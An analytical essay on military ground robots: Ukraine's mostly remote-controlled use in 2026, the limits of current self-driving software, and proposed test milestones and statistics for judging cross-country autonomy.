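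Ukraine uses some of its ground robots to fight. In May 2026 the Lava regiment of Ukraine's National Guard used only robots on the ground against a Russian squad that had dug into a house in Kupiansk, according to LB.ua's *Ударні НРК на фронті* (2026). Axe reported in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (2026) that Ukraine made a larger attack without soldiers later in the year, and that Russian drones stopped the 28 robots. He thought the defeat would not matter much because Ukraine is building ground robots "by the tens of thousands".

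Ukraine needs that many because it loses them quickly. On active parts of the front, a robot usually lasts three or four missions, according to InternetUA's *Понад 90% бойового маршруту на ШІ* (2026), which draws on a Radio Svoboda interview with Andrii Kopach, commander of Lava's ground robot battalion. That implies a 25% to 33% chance of losing the robot on each mission. At that rate, Ukraine would have lost about 8,000 to 10,600 robots on November's missions. The real number is presumably lower, since quieter sectors are safer.

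Russian losses are harder to determine. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, notes that the Ukrainian General Staff counted only 3,213 from 2022 to 23 November 2026. The General Staff's total and the one in the title must count different things; one may include robots that Ukraine hit but did not destroy. Neither gives a loss rate without the number of Russian missions.

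The Ukrainian mission count is also incomplete because it excludes failed missions. November's 31,769 successes could have come from 33,000 attempts or from 60,000. Units log each successful mission in Delta, the military's battlefield software, and earn points to spend on equipment after specialists from the government's Brave1 technology cluster check the entries. The checks make it hard to invent missions, but the points give units a reason to make many short trips and to log all of them.

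### Who does the driving

UNITED24 Media calls the robots "remotely operated platforms". Because the link can run through satellites, operators can work far from the front, and the robot maker DevDroid says its own can be hundreds of kilometres away, according to 24 Канал's *Операторы могут управлять НРК на расстоянии*. The company has also tested control from outside Ukraine, but only on training grounds. By contrast, the short radio "tether" of the American RCV prototypes of 2024 kept their crews close behind them.

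The ministry does not appear to have published the share of missions in which software did any of the driving. The best clue is that a unit first announced a mostly autonomous mission only on 28 October 2026. The Lava regiment reported that a robot had driven itself along 93% of a 20-kilometre supply route in the Kharkiv sector, with an operator driving the other 1.4 kilometres, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026). Ukrainian robots completed about 171,000 missions from January to October, so even a thousand similar unannounced runs would be only 0.6% of the total. More robots may use software for a few seconds at a time, for instance to hold a course when the video freezes, but apparently nobody has published a count of those either.

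The October mission was an achievement under fire, but it was not cross-country autonomy, because the robot had both a road and a recorded route to follow. 24 Канал's *Уперше український НРК з ШІ здійснив місію в бойових умовах* explains that another robot had first travelled the route and scanned it with lidar to build a 3D map. During the mission, the supply robot's cameras detected the road, its edges and any obstacles. If the operator took over only once, the result gives 80% confidence that the robot averages at least 6 kilometres between interventions on routes like this one.

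UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sends AI-Powered Ground Robot on Autonomous Battlefield Mission in World First* nevertheless says the robot covered nearly 20 kilometres "without human intervention". DARPA used the same phrase about RACER. In the Ukrainian case, the regiment also released how far a person drove the robot, so readers can see how much human driving the phrase left out.

The route was also unusually easy. InternetUA reports that difficult terrain and barriers currently limit the software to an average of 20% to 30% of typical routes. This is probably a share of the distance, so on a 20-kilometre route the software would drive 4 to 6 kilometres and a person would drive the rest.

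Simpler functions are further developed. РБК-Україна's *Роботи будуть вивозити НРК на бойові задачі*, a July 2026 interview with the director of the manufacturer UGV Robotics, says the company's robots have a built-in autopilot, which can mean anything from holding a compass heading to steering around craters. LB.ua's *Tencore готує до серійного виробництва модулі AI KIT для автономного керування НРК* (2026) reports that in November the Ukrainian manufacturer Tencore was preparing to mass-produce a module that lets a robot continue its task after losing its link completely.

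Returning to base after losing the link should be easier than going forward, because the robot can retrace ground it has just crossed. It is unclear how many Ukrainian robots did this in 2026.

| Autonomous function | Public evidence from 2026 | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in autopilot | UGV Robotics had it by July | Not published |
| Continuing a task after losing the link | Tencore was preparing mass production in November | Not published |
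| Returning to base | No clear count | A usable track back |
| Following a scanned road | Lava announced its first combat mission in October | An earlier scan and an operator for hard sections |
| Crossing unfamiliar country | No reported combat mission | |

### Why remote control may be enough

The growth in missions is the best evidence that armies need autonomy less than vendors suggest. Ukraine quadrupled its monthly ground-robot missions between January and October, before Lava announced its first autonomous mission, so a lack of self-driving software was not the main limit on the robots' use in January.

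The high losses also weaken the case for expensive software and sensors. A robot that survives three or four trips of 20 kilometres covers only 60 to 80 kilometres. A reliable scout would need to average 142 kilometres between interventions, about twice as far. An army would be paying for reliability that most of its robots would not survive long enough to use, and it might do better to buy more robots instead.

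Self-driving software would not have helped the 28 armed robots much either, because a drone can see and hit a moving vehicle whether a person or a computer is steering it.

Autonomy may also save less labor than it seems. If each of November's missions took one operator three hours, the driving would have occupied about 400 people a day on eight-hour shifts across the whole front. The real figure could be several times higher if missions are longer or crews are larger, but many people in a robot unit load and repair the vehicles, and self-driving software would not replace them.

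### Why units still want autonomy

The mission count leaves out the cases in which autonomy would help most. Units don't log a success when jamming cuts the link and the robot never arrives, and they have no mission to log when commanders expect jamming and don't send a robot. So the 203,019 missions show that remote control often works, but not that it works everywhere Ukraine needs it.

Lava's interest in self-driving is also informative, because the regiment already has remote control and knows its limits. Its specialists helped set the requirements for the new software and tested it in the field. Kopach told Militarnyi that the system turns the operator from a driver into a dispatcher, who might eventually supervise several vehicles. The regiment also wants to depend less on Starlink, the American satellite network. Its commander may be enthusiastic about his own project, but he is more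 credible than most promoters because he has said that the software can't handle most of a typical route.

Another reason is that remote drivers make mistakes. 24 Канал reports that driving by hand requires long periods of concentration and that an error can ruin a mission. In November, soldiers had to help a robot that had driven onto sand beside a road in the Donetsk region. If a remote driver steered it there, a fair comparison of remote and autonomous driving should count that as a failure of remote control. Software is worth using if it drives better than a tired person watching a video feed. Nobody seems to have published how often Ukrainian operators get their robots stuck.

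Kopach also argues that self-driving robots will survive longer, because an operator who isn't steering can watch for drones, mines and ambushes. This is plausible but untested. It would help to know how the robots are lost. Self-driving software could save a lot of them if many lose contact with their operators and then sit still until a drone finds them, but it will save few if most are hit while driving normally.

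To get through a jammed area, a robot may not need to drive itself very far. If jamming covers 3 kilometres of a 20-kilometre route, software that can reliably drive those 3 kilometres is more valuable than software that drives 93% of the route but stops inside the jammed area. In the October mission, the operator took over just before the robot reached dense vegetation. Without a link to the operator, it would presumably have been stranded there.

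Having to scan the route first is another weakness. A robot mapping a 20-kilometre route faces the same drones as the robot that follows it, and shelling can change the road afterwards. Scanning may be worthwhile when a unit supplies the same positions every night. But an armored brigade advancing over new ground can't send a mapping robot everywhere first, so scouting needs cross-country autonomy much more than supply does.

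There is strong evidence from Ukraine that remotely driven robots are useful, and fairly good evidence that units want software to drive them when the control link drops. There is weak evidence of demand for vehicles that can cross any terrain alone, because supply runs seldom require that.

### The RAND exercise

RAND researchers compared remote control with autonomy directly, but only in a tabletop wargame. For *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues adapted a commercial game and had participants play it twice. The scenario, described in Wallace and Mills's *Soggy Boots on Everest and Robotic Warfare* (2021), was set in the Baltic states in the 2030s. An American infantry company with light and medium RCVs and aerial drones attacked a Russian company defending a concealed position.

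In the baseline game, soldiers controlled the RCVs by what Wallace and Mills call "augmented teleoperation", meaning remote control with some help from software. A control vehicle needed a direct line of sight to its robots, could not control them under electronic attack, and could handle only two. The Americans therefore couldn't mass robots against one position. The Russians could also disable robots by knocking out the control vehicle, as Keller (2021) noted in *Armored combat vehicles experts seek to determine if expensive unmanned tanks are...*

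In the other game, the RCVs drove to good firing positions by themselves and could detect, identify and attack targets without a person. The Army did not plan to let robots do this. According to the RAND report, these vehicles "never failed to do what the players wanted".

Tarraf and colleagues found that the remotely controlled RCVs had clear disadvantages compared with both crewed and fully autonomous vehicles, and that an opponent could easily exploit these disadvantages. Players used RCVs as armed scouts and often as bait. Axe, then writing for Forbes, concluded that an army should choose either crewed or self-driving vehicles and perhaps avoid remote control, the compromise between them.

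The exercise does not justify that advice. Between the games, the researchers removed the need for a link, made the driving perfect and let the robots choose their own targets. Any one of these changes might have produced most of the advantage. To find out how much self-driving helps, the researchers would have needed a third game in which the robots drove themselves but people still made every decision to fire. They would also have needed to repeat each game, because luck or what the players have learned can change the result. RAND presented the exercise mainly as a way for soldiers and engineers to work out realistic requirements.

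Events in Ukraine have since weakened some of the baseline's assumptions. Operators there don't need to see their robots or follow them in a vehicle that the enemy can destroy. The assumption about electronic attack has held up better and is still the exercise's best argument for autonomy.

### The case against waiting

Wallace and Mills called the result of the RAND games little more than a foregone conclusion because one side's robots had perfect software. They argued that the Army should field RCVs with the software it had. Both had a stake in this. Wallace worked for the Army team responsible for new combat vehicles, and Mills worked for the laboratory developing the RCVs' software.

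They mainly argue that soldiers need years of practice to use robots well, however good the software is. American troops used crude night-vision devices in Vietnam, and the Army kept improving its tactics until it could boast in the 1980s and 1990s that it "owned the night". Ukraine's experience supports this view. Its brigades built robot units and learned to use robots to supply the front while the software was still primitive.

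Wallace and Mills also expected ordinary use to give developers better data than engineering tests do. Ukraine may now have more of this data than any test program could produce. If its missions in 2026 averaged only 5 kilometres, the robots drove about a million kilometres, mostly with a person making the steering decisions that software would have to learn. Sanders of Forterra doubts that large learned models can drive off road, because the datasets do not exist. Recordings of those missions could form such a dataset if the units keep the video and steering commands together, but whether they do is not publicly known.

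They also pointed out that nobody agrees on what "full autonomy" means, so an Army that waits for it can always find a reason to wait longer. They wanted the Army to base decisions on measured performance, such as how well a unit with robots does at a combat training center. This is sensible, although a unit's overall performance doesn't measure how well its robots drive. Their strongest point is that soldiers will keep doing the most dangerous jobs, such as breaching obstacles under fire, as long as the Army waits.

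Wallace and Mills praised the Leader-Follower trucks at Fort Polk as an example of successful early fielding. Soldiers' feedback there was supposed to improve the software and reduce the number of drivers. But three years later, the Army's convoy trucks in Saudi Arabia still needed a safety driver each. Early use gives developers feedback, but it doesn't guarantee that they will fix the problems. It can also damage the trust that Wallace and Mills hoped it would build.

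Their argument also doesn't justify fielding every robot early. Ukraine can accept losing a robot after three or four missions because it builds them in huge numbers. The RCV would have cost almost $3 million, which is a lot to spend on a vehicle used to draw enemy fire.

### Two events with separate dates

Armies can field ground robots that cannot drive themselves cross-country, and Ukraine had done so on a large scale by 2026. The US Army could order remotely driven supply robots after its assessment in early 2027 even if every vehicle needed help in the woods. How soon it does so depends mostly on prices, production, training and whether the control links survive jamming. When vehicles will drive themselves cross-country depends instead on how far the software can drive over unfamiliar ground before someone has to step in. Another 200,000 remotely driven missions would not bring that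 closer unless developers learned from them.

A forecaster should therefore give one date for when ordinary units will regularly use ground robots and a later one for when those robots will cross unfamiliar terrain by themselves. An order for a thousand robots would be good evidence that the first date is near. It would be evidence about the second only if the buyer also published how often people had to take over the driving.

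## Milestones that would settle the dispute

The eight results in the table, ordered from easiest to hardest, would settle most of the dispute over cross-country autonomy. The table uses published numbers where DARPA or the Army has given any. The other numbers are proposals, because the Army now avoids setting them. Colonel Ken Bernier, its project manager for ground robots, said in February that he would rather give companies "problem statements" than rigid requirements, according to SOFX's *Army's New Robotics Hub Seeks Dual-Role UGV for Resupply and Casualty Evacuation* (2026). DefenseScoop (2026) reported that his office's notice for an infantry resupply vehicle didn't specify how much the vehicle must carry or how far.

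Neither side has committed to the dates in the last two columns. The supporters' dates are based on Boots's claim that the technology is mature, with time added to arrange the tests. The skeptics' dates triple the wait, counted from the end of 2026, because a vehicle like the National Research Council's Donkey took three times as long as the council forecast.

| Milestone | Pass mark | Origin of the numbers | Tester and place of publication | Supporters should expect it by the end of | Skeptics should expect it no sooner than the end of |
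|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen ground by day | At least 10 km between interventions, with 80% confidence, on each type of ground; average speed of 18 km/h | RACER goals; confidence level proposed | Aberdeen Test Center; public Army summary | 2027 | 2029 |
| Night, rain, dust and thick vegetation | At most 3 interventions in 60 km in each condition | Proposed, from the RACER goal | Same | 2027 | 2029 |
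| One soldier, four moving vehicles | Helping them drive takes at most 10% of the soldier's time over 600 km | Rasch's ratio; the rest proposed | Army unit with independent testers; public Army summary | 2028 | 2032 |
| 15 km with GPS and radio jammed | At least 28 of 29 runs arrive | Young's scouting distance; the rest proposed | Same | 2028 | 2032 |
| A month without company engineers | At most 5 interventions in 1,200 km | Proposed | Army or Marine unit; public summary of its log | 2028 | 2032 |
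| Clearance to drive near soldiers on foot | No contact in 299 staged encounters; no safety operator | Proposed | Army safety testers; public clearance and its conditions | 2029 | 2035 |
| Favorable operational test | At least 90% of missions completed without a person driving | Proposed | Pentagon's test office; its annual report | 2029 | 2035 |
| Repeat order under a program of record | At least 100 more vehicles, a year or more after the first delivery | Proposed | The service that buys them; budget documents | 2030 | 2038 |

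### Reasons for the pass marks

In the first phase of RACER, DARPA wanted vehicles to average 18 km/h on courses of about 5 kilometres, with no more than one intervention every 2 kilometres. In the second phase, it wanted 29 km/h over 15 to 30 kilometres or more, with no more than one intervention every 10 kilometres. DARPA chose these speeds with tanks in mind. A supply vehicle doesn't have to keep up with a tank, so 18 km/h is enough for the easiest milestone.

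A tester could also adopt DARPA's original rules about what teams may know. Under those rules, teams got waypoints, course boundaries and a 1:50,000 map. Satellite positions were accurate only to about 10 metres, and teams could not use maps from earlier runs.

A vehicle that only just passed would still be a poor scout, but it would be about 13 times better than the best version in the July 2026 trials of the Yamaha all-terrain vehicle, and on ground its developers had never seen. The tester should also list collisions separately, as Triest and colleagues do. They argue that better planning and backtracking can deal with many of the interventions for lack of progress, but not with collisions.

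RACER's first-phase conditions included only moderate dust, moderate rain or snow, light fog and possibly night, so a separate test in bad conditions is necessary. Wet ground alone caused five of the eight interventions on the long route in *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability*. Sixty kilometres with three interventions is just enough to show, with 80% confidence, an average of at least 10 kilometres between interventions. Four such tests come to 240 kilometres. The tester should also send a remotely driven vehicle over the same courses, because if it too gets stuck in the rain, the ground may be too soft for any driver. DARPA's notice for RACER, which HigherGov (2020) reproduces, required performance at least equal to that of a human driver or a teleoperated vehicle.

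In the supervision test, all four vehicles have to be moving at once, unlike at Fort Knox. Five soldiers could each supervise four vehicles for two hours at 15 km/h, for a total of 600 kilometres. If each intervention takes three minutes, the 10% limit allows 20 of them, or one every 30 kilometres. Each soldier would then have most of the time left for cameras, weapons and the enemy. That would be a large change from the ratio of two soldiers to one robot that Colonel Scott Shaw, then responsible for developing such capabilities at Fort Moore, told Soldier Systems applied in some cases.

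The jammed mission is harder because it requires a much lower failure rate. Completing 28 of 29 runs shows, with 80% confidence, that a vehicle will complete at least 90% of similar runs. At a constant failure rate, a 90% completion rate requires an average of 142 kilometres between interventions. The vehicle should arrive within an hour and within 150 metres of its destination, which is close enough for scouting. The result is hard to dispute because nobody can help a vehicle that has no radio link, and its arrival is easy to check. Testers who can't get permission to jam a large area could disconnect the vehicle's antennas instead.

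A month with an ordinary unit would test maintenance as well as driving. Four vehicles each driving 10 kilometres a day would cover 1,200 kilometres in 30 days. Five interventions over that distance are consistent, at 80% confidence, with the same 142-kilometre average. Soldiers should be able to start at least three of the four vehicles every morning, and the company should not change the software. This last condition may conflict with the U.S. Army's plans, because its briefing on mission autonomy lists a system for updating software in the field. If the Army insists on updates, the unit should record the software version with every intervention.

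The safety milestone is a general clearance for the vehicle to drive near soldiers on foot, choosing its own path with no operator ready to stop it. Someone has presumably approved at least one use near soldiers, because an ULTRA cleared wire alongside troops on foot in Morocco. General clearance is hard to reduce to one number, but if testers stage 299 encounters with dummies and the vehicle touches none of them, they can say with 95% confidence that it hits someone in fewer than 1% of such encounters. At five minutes each, the encounters would take about 25 hours. Some of the dummies should lie in tall grass, because developers are teaching software to drive through grass that older software would have stopped for.

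Even so, one contact in a hundred encounters would be far too many in normal service, and proving an acceptably low rate would take hundreds of thousands of kilometres of driving. Testers would therefore also need evidence that the vehicle slows near people and has an emergency stop that works independently of the driving software.

An operational test takes time even for a simple vehicle with a driver. The Army began fielding the Infantry Squad Vehicle in 2021, completed its initial operational test while units were training on it, and approved full-rate production in April 2023, according to Army Recognition. For a self-driving vehicle that reached its first unit in 2027, a favorable test report by 2029 would be fast. The report would have to distinguish missions the software drove from those a soldier drove remotely, because otherwise a good teleoperated vehicle could pass.

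A repeat order comes last because it depends on budgets and prices as well as driving. One hundred vehicles is roughly eight times the Marines' first order, and a year would give them time to find out what goes wrong. Since General George wanted to stop using "program of record" for autonomous systems, an order from a service's own regular budget should also count, provided the service publishes a minimum performance requirement for autonomous driving. Without that condition, the order could be for remotely driven robots. Shephard's *A medium UGV market emerges as the US weighs up its options* names S-MET, the Army's small cargo carrier, as notable progress after a series of failed programs, but a cargo carrier can succeed with very little autonomy.

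### Scoring a trial report

Suppose that in summer 2027 the Army publishes a report on two supply vehicles from one company. Over several days, they drove a total of 300 kilometres in daylight, with frozen software, at a training area new to the company. They averaged 20 km/h over 15 hours, including stops, and people had to take over four times. This hypothetical distance is realistic, since RACER's light vehicles covered about 240 kilometres in one experiment in Texas in 2023.

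The simple average is 75 kilometres between interventions. The 80% lower bound is 2 × 300 / 13.44, or about 45 kilometres, which is well above the 10 kilometres required. The vehicles could have needed help 24 times and still passed on the total. But the pass mark applies to each type of ground, and the invented report divides the distance like this:

| Ground | Distance | Interventions | Simple average | 80% lower bound | Result |
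|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open grassland | 180 km | 0 | | 112 km | Pass |
| Scrub with ditches | 90 km | 1 | 90 km | 30 km | Pass |
| Forest | 30 km | 3 | 10 km | 5.4 km | Fail |

The vehicles therefore narrowly miss the milestone. Another 26 kilometres of forest without an intervention would lift the bound above 10, but the tester shouldn't keep driving until that happens, since many poor vehicles would eventually have a lucky stretch. A new 60-kilometre forest test that allows three interventions would be fairer.

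A buyer should also read the appendix. If it shows that operators sent new waypoints four times to steer the vehicles around thickets in the scrub, those count as interventions too. The scrub result would then be five interventions in 90 kilometres, with a lower bound of 11.4 kilometres per intervention, which barely passes.

A company could truthfully announce that the vehicles averaged 75 kilometres between the times they needed help, a hundred times the best figure from the July research trials, and a skeptic could just as truthfully reply that they needed help every 10 kilometres in the forest. The report also couldn't show whether the vehicles were good enough for scouting, because even a vehicle with a true average of 142 kilometres would need help four or more times in about one in six such trials. On this evidence the Army could reasonably use the vehicles on open ground, but it should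 not send them through a forest where nobody could reach them.

### Results that would count against each side

The evidence against supporters would be strongest if, in a fair test in 2027, every leading company's vehicle needed help more often than once every 10 kilometres by day. Boots says the technology is mature now, so he could not easily blame such a result on the need for more research. If the vehicles needed help every 5 kilometres but only in rain, the result would be less damaging, but it would count against claims about robustness and "a very wide range" of terrain.

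Skeptics would have to give up most of their case if a vehicle completed the jammed mission in an independent test. Complaints like Dean's about "a lot of interventions" would no longer describe the best available software. If two companies passed the tests in bad conditions, skeptics should at least predict dates several years earlier than they do now. They could still reasonably doubt that the Army would buy the vehicles, or that soldiers could maintain them.

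Both sides would probably claim victory if vehicles passed in desert and grassland but failed in forest. Supporters would be right that the vehicles were useful, and skeptics that they were not robust. Alex Miller's plan to match companies to particular missions would also look sensible. The two sides should agree on this interpretation beforehand, because a split result is quite likely.

If nobody publishes a pass, that is also evidence, although it is weaker. Suppose there is a 60% chance that someone will publish a pass on unseen ground by the end of 2028 if the software is good enough, and a 10% chance if it isn't, since a test might be lenient. Both figures are guesses. Under these assumptions, someone who starts out thinking it 50% likely that the software is good enough should lower that to 31% if nobody has published a pass by then. Secrecy would make the lack of a published pass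 less informative, but companies with excellent figures have a strong commercial reason to ask the Army to release them.

### Announcements that should change few minds

New contracts are weak evidence about driving, and additions to existing ones are weaker still. Nexithon Technologies' *The First Robot Contract* (2026) reports, under a heading that ground autonomy had "reached a program of record", that Overland AI's Marine award grew from $20 million to $25 million in four months and now reaches special operations forces and the Army. But the award is an other transaction agreement (OTA), and the customers enlarged it about five months before the Marines expected their first vehicles. They responded reasonably to a promising product, but they had no experience with the delivered vehicles.

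Company videos and top speeds wouldn't settle the dispute. A company chooses which run to show, and viewers can't tell how many attempts came before it. A vehicle can reach its top speed on one good stretch of ground, even if it drives slowly elsewhere.

The share of a route that software drives is less informative than it sounds. In the trials by Bonilla and colleagues, the best version drove 99% of the distance itself, but the route was only about 1.1 kilometres long, so this is poor evidence about a 15-kilometre mission. The longest stretch that any version drove without help was 810 metres, which took almost 22 minutes, slower than a walk. On such a short route, the software could not have gone much farther.

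Counts of vehicles in service are also hard to interpret. Forterra puts the number of autonomous systems fielded for the US military at more than 250, but that includes robotaxis for soldiers at an Army hospital at Fort Bragg (Nieberg 2026, *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas*). In such a total, a hospital shuttle counts as much as a vehicle that evacuates the wounded under fire.

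Another announcement likely in 2027 is that a vehicle is available through the Pentagon's Drone Marketplace, an online catalogue. Harper reports that GroundBreaker 1 was part of an effort to add ground vehicles to the catalogue. A listing would make a vehicle easier to order but would not show how often it needs help.

### Driverless cars on Army bases

A success in the Army's driverless-car pilot is the announcement most likely to mislead, because two of the companies in it also sell off-road software. The Army and the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, launched the pilot in May 2026 as the Robotic Operation for Autonomous Delivery and Sustainment (ROADS) challenge. They are offering up to $30 million in prizes for alternatives to the military's more than 150,000 ordinary cars, vans and trucks, according to Nieberg. Five teams reached the current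 stage, at Fort Benning in Georgia and Fort Hood in Texas: Applied Intuition, Bot Auto, Perrone Robotics, Forterra with May Mobility, and Overland AI with Gatik.

The vehicles arrived at Fort Benning on 4 November. For the first few weeks, people drive them around approved routes to collect mapping data. The companies then test the software until the end of the year, and each vehicle must complete tests with a safety driver before it drives with no one inside. The routes avoid the airfield, ammunition points and tactical compounds. Forterra expects that soldiers will eventually order a car through an app.

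This is a careful way to introduce driverless cars, and it could free soldiers from driving each other around. But it removes almost everything that makes cross-country driving difficult. The vehicles have roads, recorded routes and maps, and they don't have to judge whether mud will bear their weight. Forterra and Overland AI have each partnered with a company that specializes in road driving, so even a perfect result might be weak evidence about the software those two firms use off road.

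The pilot could still set a useful precedent. If the Army publishes how far each team drove and how many times its safety drivers took over, it will be harder to argue that the same numbers must stay secret for supply vehicles at a training area.

### Tests and deliveries due in 2027

Several Army and Marine efforts should produce useful data in the next year. The last column of the calendar lists what the organizers would have to publish for an outsider to learn much about autonomous driving.

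| When | Event | Figures needed |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2026–27, probably | Supply robots at Camp Ripley, Minnesota | Distance, temperature, snow depth, interventions and equipment faults |
| January–March 2027 | Project Sustainment vehicles begin tests with units | Interventions on routes new to the companies |
| Early 2027 | Operational assessment of infantry resupply prototypes | The same counts for all six companies |
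| About March 2027 | Overland AI delivers IBEX vehicles to the Marines | The Marines' log after six months of use |
| Spring 2027, or October 2027 and after | Army unit receives self-driving heavy trucks | Results of formal Army tests, with off-road driving separate |
| Mid-2027 | Autonomous missile launcher demonstrations at the exercise Talisman Sabre | Distance driven off road and interventions |
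| No public date | Full operational test of robots in Army formations | Share of missions completed without remote driving |

The infantry resupply assessment is the most important of these because one Army unit is expected to try vehicles from six companies. John reports that the Army will collect the unit's feedback. That feedback is useful, but the Army could easily count interventions too. If the assessment produces only favorable comments from soldiers, the Army will have missed an unusually easy chance to compare six products.

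An operational assessment is less than a full operational test. Soldier Systems reported that Bernier, in an earlier post, said the Army would eventually run a full test of robots working within its formations. That test was to be part of the Human Machine Integrated Formation effort, which the Army may not keep in full.

The Camp Ripley experiments will be part of an event called Northern Operational Resilience and Technology Hardening, according to Peck. The Army needs equipment that withstands extreme cold. General John Cogbill, who commands the 11th Airborne Division in Alaska, told reporters that his division's biggest problem was keeping supplies moving, and that everything breaks at minus 40 degrees (Breaking Defense's *Frozen tablets and downed drones*). *US Army, Navy research labs team up to combat Arctic cold* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants equipment that works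 at minus 50 degrees Fahrenheit, or about minus 46 Celsius. Central Minnesota rarely gets that cold even in January, so success at Camp Ripley would not show that the robots are ready for Alaska.

Snow would still be a good test of the software. It hides ditches and stumps, changes the appearance of familiar ground, and reflects laser pulses as it falls. Organizers should count driving errors and equipment faults separately, because a battery that fails in the cold is a problem for the unit but isn't evidence that the software can't recognize a snow-covered ditch.

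Delivery to the Marines around March 2027 will show only that Overland AI can build vehicles on schedule. The first useful figures could come that autumn, once Marines have used IBEX for about six months. A delivery a few months late would not be evidence of bad software, since a missing part can delay a small company's first production run.

Defense Daily has reported conflicting dates for the heavy trucks. Its earlier report, *Army To Pick Autonomy Provider For PLS Trucks This Summer*, gave early fiscal 2028 (October 2027 or soon after) for the first prototypes. *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks*, published after the Army chose Carnegie Robotics over Forterra, gave the middle of fiscal 2027. The Army may have moved to an earlier date, which would be unusual in this field, or the two dates may refer to different deliveries.

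The missile launcher trials are a minor milestone, because a launcher can fire after a person has driven it into position. Shephard's *US Army seeks CAML-Lite autonomous launcher prototypes for 2027 live-fire trials* describes vehicles that can also carry a crew, with autonomous resupply of munitions. Press coverage will probably concentrate on the missiles rather than the driving.

### Who could release the missing figures

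DARPA could do the most to settle the dispute with the least work. It set goals for RACER's intervention rate, so it presumably counted interventions. For each experiment, it could publish the total distance, the number of interventions and the average speed, without naming the teams or the hazards that stopped their vehicles. Those figures would show whether RACER met its goal of 10 kilometres between interventions.

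The Army's mission autonomy office may already have comparisons between companies. The U.S. Army's *Prototyping agreements awarded for Autonomous Tactical Vehicle System* describes a plan for formal Army tests of up to two companies before the Army chooses a supplier for the heavy trucks. If those tests took place as planned, the Army has results for Carnegie Robotics and Forterra. It may also have the takeover counts from its June 2024 assessment of commercial off-road software.

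The Pentagon's test office could publish an intervention rate, as it did in its report for fiscal 2004. Congress could require one in the annual defense act as a condition of funding production. Companies could release their own figures if their contracts allow it, and an outside laboratory could check the logs.

Forecasters could help by asking questions that someone can resolve. Nexithon Technologies asks whether autonomous ground combat will become "a real category by 2030", but two people could agree on every fact in 2030 and still answer differently. A better question would be whether, by 31 December 2028, a US government body will publish the results of a test in which a ground vehicle drove at least 300 kilometres over terrain new to its developer, with no more than 24 interventions. Twenty-four is the most interventions a 300-kilometre test could have and still show, with 80% confidence,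 that the vehicle averages at least 10 kilometres between interventions.

That question depends on both how well the vehicles perform and whether the Army publishes the results. A forecasting site could ask separately whether the Army will publish intervention counts from the 2027 resupply assessment and, if it does, whether the best company will average more than 10 kilometres between interventions. A supporter and a skeptic who agree on the chance of publication could then bet against each other on performance.
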